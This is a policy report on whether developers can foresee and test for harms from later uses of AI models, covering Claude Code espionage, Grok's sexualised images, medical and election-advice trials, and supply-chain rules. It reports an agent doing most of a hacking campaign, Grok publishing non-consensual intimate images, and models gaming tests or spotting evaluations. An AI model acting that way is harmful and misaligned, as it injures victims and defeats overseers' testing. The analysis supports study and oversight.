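Developers testing for this harm could also miss conversations that mix emotional support with practical help if they test the two separately. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 100 expressive conversations from each of their four countries and found that nearly all included a request for information, advice or help with a task. In one, a user listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does.

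### Espionage with Claude Code

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. The group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each operation. Over ten days Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

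Anthropic had described something very similar a year earlier, in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more investigation, and gave "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" as an example. That version came out four months before Anthropic first offered Claude Code to customers. Outsiders also knew that governments were interested. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using OpenAI's models, although mostly for simple tasks such as research and translation.

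The last warning was the most specific, but it came only about three weeks before Anthropic found the espionage campaign. On 27 August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic therefore knew that an attacker could use a coding agent in this way, though its staff may have been surprised by how much of the espionage work the agent did unaided.

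Anthropic acted on what it had foreseen by banning such use, monitoring for it and stopping the cases it found. But its policy set no capability threshold for cyber operations, so its evidence of growing ability did not by itself require stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic could argue that a threshold would have helped little, because the same ability to work through a large computer system makes the agent useful to honest programmers and security staff.

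Of the three cases, this one is the best evidence for monitoring after release. A developer can't easily tell before release which customers will be spies, but it can later look for accounts that behave like spies. Anthropic's monitoring caught the group only after it had entered some organisations, and it worked only because the model ran on Anthropic's own servers. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had released too few technical details for others to check its account.

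### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easier to edit posted pictures with Grok, the chat assistant of xAI, which owned X at the time. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own photograph.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in that period, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The researchers didn't look at the requests, so they couldn't say how many images began as a photograph of a real person who had not consented.

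On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it would block all users from making edits that show real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. Reuters reporters could still get some sexualised images from Grok in tests they published in early February.

Pornographic deepfakes were a well-known harm years before xAI released Grok's video tool. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online (videos that AI had altered to show someone doing something they never did) and found that 96 per cent were pornography made without consent. xAI's acceptable use policy, from January 2025, forbade depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's new video tool produced topless clips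 of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Consumer groups then called for an official investigation.

xAI therefore knew about the kind of harm, had banned it on paper and had seen its own product cause it four months earlier. It could also have tested for it cheaply. Ten people with 100 photographs of consenting adults could have tried the obvious requests in an afternoon. If Grok had agreed to even one request in ten, testers who made 100 attempts would almost certainly have found out.

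The scale was harder to predict, because people copied requests they had seen others make. But X chose to post the results in public, where anyone could see and repeat them. The British media regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general both opened investigations within three weeks of the surge, which suggests that the problem wasn't hard to notice.

### What each framework asked of the developers

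The table below applies the rules as they stood when each harm occurred. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, so their rows describe what a company following them should have done. The known victims in the lawsuits against OpenAI lived in North America, so the EU row shows what would have applied to similar harm in Europe.

| Framework | ChatGPT and emotional reliance | Claude Code and espionage | Grok and sexualised images |
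|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | OpenAI should have looked for it from July 2024, when NIST listed "emotional entanglement" as a risk, and then decided how much to accept | Anthropic should have looked for it before release, because NIST had listed offensive cyber operations, and planned how to respond | xAI should have looked for it before release, because NIST had listed intimate images made without consent, and stopped once severe harm was occurring |
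| ISO/IEC 42001 | OpenAI should have assessed the effect on users before release and after major changes, then treated the risk | Anthropic, certified in January 2025, should have done the same for foreseeable misuse | xAI should have done the same for the people in the pictures |
| EU rules | OpenAI had no duty to assess GPT-4o for systemic risk until August 2027 | Anthropic had to assess cyber risk if the model came out after 1 August 2025, and under the Code report a serious breach within 5 days | X had to assess major new features before launch under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms |
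| Developer's own policy | OpenAI had no threshold for it, so nothing had to follow | Anthropic had to enforce its usage policy, but had no cyber threshold | xAI had forbidden users to do it, but had set no condition for release |

NIST's Generative AI Profile had named all three harms in a list of only twelve risks. That is impressive, and it weakens the claim that nobody can prepare for the uses of a general-purpose model. But naming a harm did not automatically trigger any action. The closest NIST comes to such a trigger is its advice to stop when severe harm is already occurring. That advice fits Grok well, since xAI could have switched off image editing and left the rest of the assistant running. It is much harder to apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to weigh several deaths, with the cause in dispute, against the benefits to hundreds of millions of people.

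Following ISO/IEC 42001 would have made it harder for xAI to overlook the people in Grok's pictures, who were not its customers, but the company could still have judged the risk acceptable and launched the feature.

The EU had the only binding rules in the table, but its main duties for AI either had not yet taken effect or did not clearly fit the cases. For example, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* leaves signatories to decide whether harm to mental health or from non-consensual intimate images is a systemic risk. They must assess manipulation that targets large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't describe a chatbot that agrees too readily with one unhappy teenager. xAI had signed this part of the Code, although it was doubtful whether its image generator counted as a model with systemic risk.

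The Code does require every signatory to assess the risk of cyberattacks, so the espionage case fits the EU's approach best. But the duty depended on the model's release date, and Anthropic didn't say which of its models the group had used.

Some of these gaps have since closed. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law defines these chatbots largely by whether they can meet a person's social needs, so it could cover some general assistants as well as products sold as companions. This definition is a sensible way to deal with a use that the developer never advertised.

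### The EU's ban on sexualised-image tools

The largest change followed the Grok case. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention such images. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Council added a ban on them to its negotiating position in March 2026 and that the Parliament included a similar one. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the surge of images on X. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

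As described earlier, the ban can apply to a general-purpose assistant with inadequate safeguards, whatever its provider intended. The provider has to account for predictable ways of getting round its filters, and correct any misuse that it observes or that people report.

The European Parliament and Council's examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. Their expectations also depend on how a company releases its model, for instance whether anyone can download it.

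Deployers break the ban only if they use a system with the aim of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency may lawfully use an image generator with poor safeguards to draw a sofa, even though the provider broke the law by selling the generator.

If the ban had applied in December 2025, xAI would have struggled to argue that its safeguards were adequate, at least for nude images. But the ban covers only realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, so it would not have applied to all the images that caused outrage. The European Parliament and Council expressly exclude partly nude images that show neither. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult would therefore fall outside the ban, even if it was humiliating and the woman had clearly objected. Many of the estimated 3 million images may have been of this kind. Other laws on privacy, harassment and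 online platforms might still apply to them.

Lawmakers had reason to draw the line there, since people edit holiday photographs and try on swimwear in online shops, and a provider can recognise nudity more reliably than humiliation. But they wrote the ban after seeing how people had misused Grok, and it still leaves out one of the most common requests. A rule written before anyone had seen the misuse would probably have missed more.

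### How far three cases can go

The three cases show that developers can sometimes foresee harm from later uses. In each case, someone had described the harm in writing before it happened, and the developer had either written the description or could easily have found it. An assessment before release could have included all three harms.

These three cases can't show how often later uses are foreseeable in general. Even if they had been drawn at random from all harmful uses, three foreseen harms out of three would be statistically compatible with a true share as low as 37 per cent. In fact, they are famous cases, and they became famous partly because they involve dangers that journalists and researchers were already watching for. A harm that nobody had imagined, like the small disadvantage to older job applicants described earlier, might go unnoticed for years. The sample also leaves out harms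 that developers prevented, because fixing a problem before release seldom makes the news.

Hindsight also makes warnings seem more useful than they were. Suppose researchers had warned of 1,000 possible harms, and ten serious harms later occurred, nine of them on the list. People could then say that 90 per cent of the harms had been foreseen. But fewer than 1 per cent of the warnings came true, and a developer could not have tested for all 1,000 with equal care before release.

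This is the best reply from those who would rather learn after release, and it has some force for emotional reliance, where the early warnings were broad and gave little information about how many people would be affected. It is weak for Grok, because xAI had named the harm in its own policy and a reporter had already shown its product causing it, so xAI didn't have to pick one warning out of 1,000.

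The cases also don't prove that acting earlier would have prevented the harm. If OpenAI had tested for emotional reliance in 2024, it might have found nothing alarming in short conversations. The spies might have switched to another company's model. The effect of acting earlier is easier to judge for Grok, because X eventually introduced the kind of block it could have had from the start.

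## Do tests of a model predict harm in use?

Foreseeing a harm helps a developer only if the developer can find a test that reveals it. Most of the approaches described so far rely partly on tests before release, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how well the results predict what happens once people use the model.

In older fields, engineers test a product in the conditions it will face. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper contrasts downstream safety with "upstream" safety, which covers questions about the model that don't depend on one application, such as whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

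### Whether safety is a property of a model

A well-known argument against relying on upstream tests comes from AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter in March 2024. It is mainly about misuse, and has four steps:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a dangerous link, can read exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger lies in the page behind the link.
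2. The model usually lacks those facts, and a criminal can keep them from it by asking only for the email and adding the link later.
3. Without those facts, the model can't refuse only the harmful requests. It has to refuse every request of that kind or help with some harmful ones.
4. For most kinds of request, refusing them all would cost too much, because honest people need emails too.

Suppose people ask a model for a million workplace emails, 1,000 of them for phishing, and the phishing requests are worded just like the rest. To stop 900 of the phishing emails, the model would have to refuse nine in ten of all requests, including about 899,000 legitimate ones.

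Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also think testers shouldn't expect to learn much by checking whether people can misuse a model, because people can misuse any model.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the first step doesn't always hold, since sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally treated intimate images made without consent as another exception, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check whether the person pictured agreed. The fourth step fails for these images instead, because many developers are willing to refuse all nudity. The EU's ban on tools that make intimate images without consent relies on a similar trade-off.

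The second step is weaker now than it was in 2024. A model that writes one email has only the request as context, but an agent that works inside a company's network for hours also has the machines, the files and the results of its actions. An attacker can still claim to be an authorised security tester. The developer has more context than the model because the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account together. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by monitoring accounts in this way, which supports the conclusion that much of the defence belongs outside the model.

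A reply to the essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. This is a reasonable correction to the essay's title, but it doesn't undermine most of the essay's reasoning about phishing.

### When a model can't do the task

A more serious reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume the model can do what the attacker asks. If it can't, even with good tools and skilled help, the missing context makes no difference. This reasoning is valid, and capability thresholds rest on it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to look for new offensive abilities, to give society early warning.

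However, the argument works only when a model clearly fails the tests, and developers can show this less often than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Once a model has the ability, as Astra did for cyberattacks, missing context is again a problem, because a request to find flaws in a booking program may read the same whether it comes from the program's maker or a criminal.

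Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks some ability also do not cover harms that need only ordinary abilities. An assistant needs only to read CVs to rank job applicants unfairly, and only to hold a friendly conversation to encourage an unhappy teenager in harmful ways. Customers want both abilities, so developers cannot show that a good assistant lacks them.

Even where ability is the right thing to measure, testing before release became harder during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some models score well by exploiting loopholes in a test, without having the skill it was supposed to measure. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

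Bengio and colleagues also describe performance as "jagged". Leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still do poorly on tasks that look simpler, such as recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. A hospital therefore can't judge from a high average score on hard questions whether a model will respond well to a confused patient.

### Medical advice with and without a patient

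*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led by researchers at Oxford, that is close to the triage example. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

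The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
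|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| The models while talking to participants, on average | About 69% | – |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than participants using a model | About as often as participants using a model |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. On this measure, people did better without the models, even though the models could give the right answer almost every time.

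The table shows that accuracy fell in two stages. Some of the drop happened during the conversation, partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

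The rest disappeared when participants chose their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. A participant with no medical training had to work out which to believe.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. A developer that relied on either test would have expected much better advice than people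 got.

The participants were reading about an invented illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. All three models are also far behind those of late 2026; GPT-4o, for example, came out in May 2024. Better questions from a newer model might prevent much of the loss during the conversation, but the patient would still have to decide whether to follow its advice.

Newer models also can't improve much on 94.9 per cent. If a developer made its model far better at questioning patients, a test that gives the model the whole scenario would barely show the improvement. The developer would need a new trial with real people to measure it, and so would a hospital checking whether the old result still applied.

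Professionals have similar trouble using AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors did only slightly better at diagnosis with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

In a review of 19 earlier studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) also recommend assessing each use and group of users separately rather than judging such tools in general. They found that language models chose the right level of care 57.8 to 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 to 62.4 per cent for lay people. In the Oxford-led trial, however, patients with a model did no better than patients without one.

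Narayanan and Kapoor excluded reliance on flawed medical advice from their argument, writing that for such harms "studying models makes sense". The trial suggests that studying models is not enough even for these harms. It would have revealed the extent of the models' medical knowledge, but not that people would fail to benefit from it.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's score can also make it look more dangerous than it is, because the score doesn't measure how well a person performs with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological procedures. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at first included Claude Opus 4 and o3 and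 later GPT-5. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. On one that tests practical problem-solving in virology, o3 had scored about 44 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of about 22 per cent for specialists answering questions in their own areas.

In the laboratory, about four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core procedures, compared with about five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The models had outscored specialists on written questions, yet they made no measurable difference to whether novices finished the work. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that handling materials is harder for an attacker than finding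 information.

This result offers little reassurance. So few people finished that the trial had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. Participants couldn't study the subject outside their sessions, whereas an attacker could spend months on it. The result also applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and is weak evidence about a trained team using late-2026 models.

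The two trials suggest that a model's test score is closer to an upper limit on what people will achieve with its advice, so developers should read high scores differently depending on the harm. A developer that treats a high score in biology as a sign of danger may add safeguards it didn't strictly need, which is an acceptable mistake when the possible harm is a biological attack. But patients may get worse help than the developer expects if it treats a high score in medicine as a sign of safety.

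The limit matters less when a model does the work itself. Claude did most of the work in the espionage campaign, so the outcome depended little on whether anyone understood its advice. A test in which an agent attacks a practice network alone is quite similar to that kind of use if the tools and defences are realistic, and much more similar than an exam is to a conversation with a patient.

### Three tests of the same application

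NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies these differences by testing the same application in three ways. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing, which checks what the application can do; red teaming, in which people try to make it break its rules; and field testing, in which people use it as they normally would.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for risky ones. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around dietary restrictions, and a third gave travel advice, which let testers look for confident false statements.

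Reviewers assessed 508 conversations, and the people who had used the applications filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published these examples:

| Type of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing with fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
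| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so the results can be compared only within a column. The travel planner and the TV guide looked less risky under the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, and the meal planner looked more than twice as risky.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of this. The meal planner was tested on only eight, including requests for burgers for people with a nut allergy or coeliac disease, and for burgers that were "the more raw, the better". People in the field test asked about meals they wanted to eat, and few of them are likely to have made requests as difficult as these.

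A developer could not use a single correction to estimate risk in the field from the fixed-prompt scores of all three applications. The field score was about 3.3 times the fixed-prompt score for the travel planner, 1.9 times for the TV guide and 0.4 times for the meal planner.

Users and reviewers also disagreed about the same field tests. The meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on the reviewers' assessments. The travel planner showed a similar difference, but users of the TV guide saw more risk than the reviewers did. Developers that rely on user reports after release could miss errors that users don't notice.

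The pilot was small and the stakes were low, so the scores are better evidence that the three methods disagree than of how much they disagree. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty. In September 2026 it published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind. It has also drafted TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for AI evaluation, and took comments on the draft until 6 October.

### Which version of a chatbot to test

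A realistic test can still mislead if the testers use a different version of the product from the one the public uses, and a dispute over election information shows how this can happen. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using common questions from Google's search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. About 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

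Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. NPR reported the exchange in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

The reply is good if the comparison was large enough. With 50 answers from each version, for example, a standard statistical test would miss a real difference between error rates of 33 and 20 per cent about two-thirds of the time. Publishing the paired answers would let other people judge the comparison.

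Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because a consumer chatbot adds its own instructions, tools and filters to the model. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. Developers also made this objection about tests in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to reflect their work on voter information best, while Anthropic planned to introduce its election safeguards on its own chatbot first.

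A model's answers through an API can differ greatly from its answers in the company's own chatbot. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that Claude replied that it had no "definitive view" when asked through the API whether climate change was a hoax. Proof News attributes such differences to the extra safeguards that companies put on their own chatbots.

A safeguard on Anthropic's website doesn't protect a voter who uses another company's app built on Claude. Tests through the API are closer to what downstream providers receive, and tests on the website are closer to what Anthropic's own users see, so a developer that wants to know about both groups has to run both tests.

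Even a web test usually leaves out the chatbot's memory of its user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which 160 people in five states asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the political slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers had used memory.

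In these preliminary results, memory changed the political slant of answers by about 0.1 points more than the normal variation between two answers to the same question, and on average moved them towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A tester with a new account would therefore have got a fairly accurate picture of political slant. The same may not be true of emotional reliance, where months of earlier conversations could matter much more.

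Products also change while people are studying them. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Google's AI began replacing some written summaries with lists of links in early February 2026, partway through the study, so the results from January no longer described what many voters saw. A hospital faces the same problem if it tests its symptom checker in March and the developer changes the underlying model in April. The hospital has no reason to repeat the test unless somebody tells it about the change.

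## Can limits on use be passed down the supply chain?

A hospital will learn that the model behind its symptom checker has changed only if the upstream developer tells the software firm and the firm tells the hospital. The developer, in turn, won't know that the hospital has started using the checker for children unless somebody reports it. All the frameworks described so far depend on this exchange of information, including NIST's advice on downstream acquirers and the supplier and customer controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

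If the exchange works, unknown uses become much less of a problem. The developer states which uses it has tested and which the model is unfit for. Anyone who wants to use the model beyond those limits assesses the new use or asks the developer to, so nobody has to predict every use in advance. Carmakers, chemical companies and doctors have worked under similar rules for years.

### Car parts built on assumptions

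ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers using it normally start with a known function, such as braking, and rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in a situation where it could occur, and how easily they could avoid it. A chip maker can't do this if it sells the same chip for brakes, airbags and electric windows.

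The standard therefore lets the chip maker treat the chip as a "safety element out of context". The maker assumes a typical use, writes down the safety requirements that follow from that use and what it expects from the rest of the car, and designs the chip to match. The company that builds the chip into a car, called the integrator, must check those assumptions against the car's actual design. If one is wrong, the integrator can change the car, have the chip changed, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

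For instance, the chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. An integrator whose circuit takes 50 milliseconds then knows which assumption does not hold.

There is little public evidence of how reliably integrators make these checks, because car companies seldom publish their safety files. An accident in another industry shows what can happen when they don't. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's guidance software, which relied on a value linked to horizontal speed staying small enough to fit into 16 bits. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the value became too large, and the guidance units shut down. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's flight path, and that the assumption about the value's size was very hard to find in the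 large volume of documents.

A model developer could also publish assumptions, such as "a nurse reviews every triage answer", and a hospital could easily check that one. But the integrator of a chip also relies on the chip meeting its specification, and a developer can't specify a model's behaviour nearly as tightly. It can't promise, for example, that the model will never tell a patient with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room. A developer can also replace a hosted model overnight, whereas a chip stays the same once it is in the car. Integrators in the car industry are engineering companies with their own safety staff, while a firm of five people selling a symptom checker may have none.

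### Chemicals under REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has a fuller procedure for uses that the supplier didn't expect. Suppliers of larger quantities of a hazardous substance prepare exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions for using it safely, such as ventilation and gloves. They attach these scenarios to the safety data sheet that customers receive.

*Downstream Users* (2011), a part of the law, sets the rules for those customers. A firm may tell its supplier in writing about a use that the scenarios leave out. The supplier then has to assess that use or, if it can't support it for health or environmental reasons, explain why in writing. A firm that goes outside the scenarios, or does something its supplier advises against, must generally prepare its own safety report and notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Some exemptions apply, for example to firms that use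 less than a tonne a year. A guide from the Irish regulator, HSA, also titled *Downstream Users*, lists other ways to comply, including changing the conditions of use, finding another supplier or giving up the substance.

In principle, this deals with almost every unexpected use by a business. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) describes how it worked in practice, based on 898 inspections that 29 countries carried out in 2017. Among firms that mix or resell chemicals, 43 per cent had identified a use that their supplier hadn't covered, and 70 per cent of those had not told the supplier. About 10 per cent of the end users, roughly 36 companies, were working outside the conditions in the scenarios they had received, and only one of them had prepared its own safety report as a result.

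Some of the others may have been exempt, and the inspectors didn't choose a representative sample. Still, the results suggest that firms seldom report an unexpected use voluntarily, even when the law gives them a right to have it assessed. When they do, the supplier may still not cover it. According to ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports*, the agency received 1,132 reports between May 2011 and December 2018, or about 150 a year. The most common reason, given 1,076 times, was that the supplier had not covered a use the firm had told it about. Firms also cited the burden of communicating (183 times) and business secrets (44 times).

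Information travelled down the chain more reliably, but it wasn't always useful. ECHA concluded in *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* (2018) that companies had systems for passing information on, but that its quality needed to improve significantly. About three-quarters of suppliers sent every customer the same set of scenarios, and a third of the sets contained more than ten, so customers had to find their own use among them. In a later inspection project, covered in Textination's *ECHA*, 18 per cent of the data sheets checked lacked the required scenarios, although inspectors had seen improvements in recent years.

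A chemical supplier has an easier task than a model developer in some respects. The properties of ethanol don't change, inspectors can measure how much of it is in the air, and a few dozen scenarios may cover its main uses, while a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. REACH also doesn't count consumers as downstream users, so it has no equivalent of the patient who types symptoms into a chatbot at home.

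A developer that hosts its model is better placed than a chemical supplier to learn how customers use its product. The supplier can't see into its customers' factories, but the developer can analyse the requests it receives. It could discover, without waiting for a software firm to tell it, that the firm's product now handles children's symptoms.

### Drugs prescribed off-label

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for the uses on its label, based on evidence for those uses. Doctors may still prescribe it off-label, for other uses, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for them.

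There are good reasons to let doctors prescribe drugs off-label. Drug trials often leave out children, pregnant women and people with rare diseases, so a ban would deny many of them treatment. The doctor also knows the patient, as the hospital in the triage example knows its nurses.

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that off-label prescribing made up 21 per cent of US use of common drugs in 2001, and that 73 per cent of it had little or no scientific support. Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and reported in 2016 that off-label use had a 44 per cent higher rate of adverse drug events than approved use. Off-label use supported by strong evidence had about the same rate as approved use.

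This suggests that off-label use harms patients mainly when there is no good evidence for it. The same could be true of a model. A clinic that carefully tests a general assistant before using it for triage may be safer than one that follows the developer's instructions without testing anything.

The Quebec study was possible because doctors entered a reason for each prescription into an electronic record. People don't give a reason when they send a request to a model, so the developer has to infer it. The comparison also fails because a general-purpose model has no approved use to depart from. A doctor also has medical training, a licence that can be revoked and a duty to the patient. A manager who ranks job applicants with a chat assistant may have no relevant training and never meet most of the people affected.

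Regulators have had more success acting against sellers. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle several US cases, including one over promoting an antidepressant for use in children, which had not been approved. The European Commission's draft rule on assistants advertised for any task also focuses on what the seller says, which is easier to prove than what each user does.

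### What EU developers have to pass on

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to firms that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The information must enable these firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum information required. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they have systemic risk.

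The table compares the annex with what the maker of the symptom checker would want to know.

| What the software firm wants to know | Whether Annex XII lists it |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the developer intended, and for what kinds of system | Yes |
| What the developer forbids | Yes, through the acceptable use policy |
| How much text the model can take in at once | Yes |
| How often the model misjudges urgent symptoms | No, though the general duty to explain limitations might cover it |
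| When the developer plans to change the model | No, though the developer must keep its documents up to date |

The developer has to disclose more about the model's intended uses than about its failures. A software firm that builds on the model could receive every required document and still have to measure the error rate itself.

The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this information. On the form, a developer can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits. "Writing, research and general assistance" would be a valid entry, but the software firm would learn nothing from it about triage. The Code is more helpful when a firm knows what to ask, because a developer that signs it agrees to give firms building on its model further information they need, normally within 14 days of a request.

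Both the article and the form reach only the firm that builds the product, so the hospital has to rely on what that firm chooses or is legally required to pass on. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the upstream developer keeps its duties for the model when another firm brings a system that uses the model to the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there. But these duties don't give the developer a right to learn what the product is used for.

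The software firm also has no equivalent of the REACH right to have a use assessed. It can ask for documents, but it can't require the developer to test the model on triage or explain in writing why it won't. Such a right would be worth adding for serious uses, because the developer would learn about the use early and a written refusal would be a clear warning to the firm. However, a large developer might receive thousands of requests and refuse most of them automatically. Experience with REACH also suggests that many firms would never ask.

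### Usage policies in practice

Developers set most limits on use through contracts. An acceptable use policy lists prohibited uses and sometimes adds conditions, such as having a professional review medical advice. A firm that builds on the model usually has to hold its own users to the same limits. The developer can monitor requests, warn a customer or close an account.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including whether they explain how they enforce their usage policies and publish enforcement statistics. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier. The topics on which companies disclosed least included how people use the models and with what effects.

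The fall is partly due to a harder test, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Meanwhile, reports of AI incidents were increasing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

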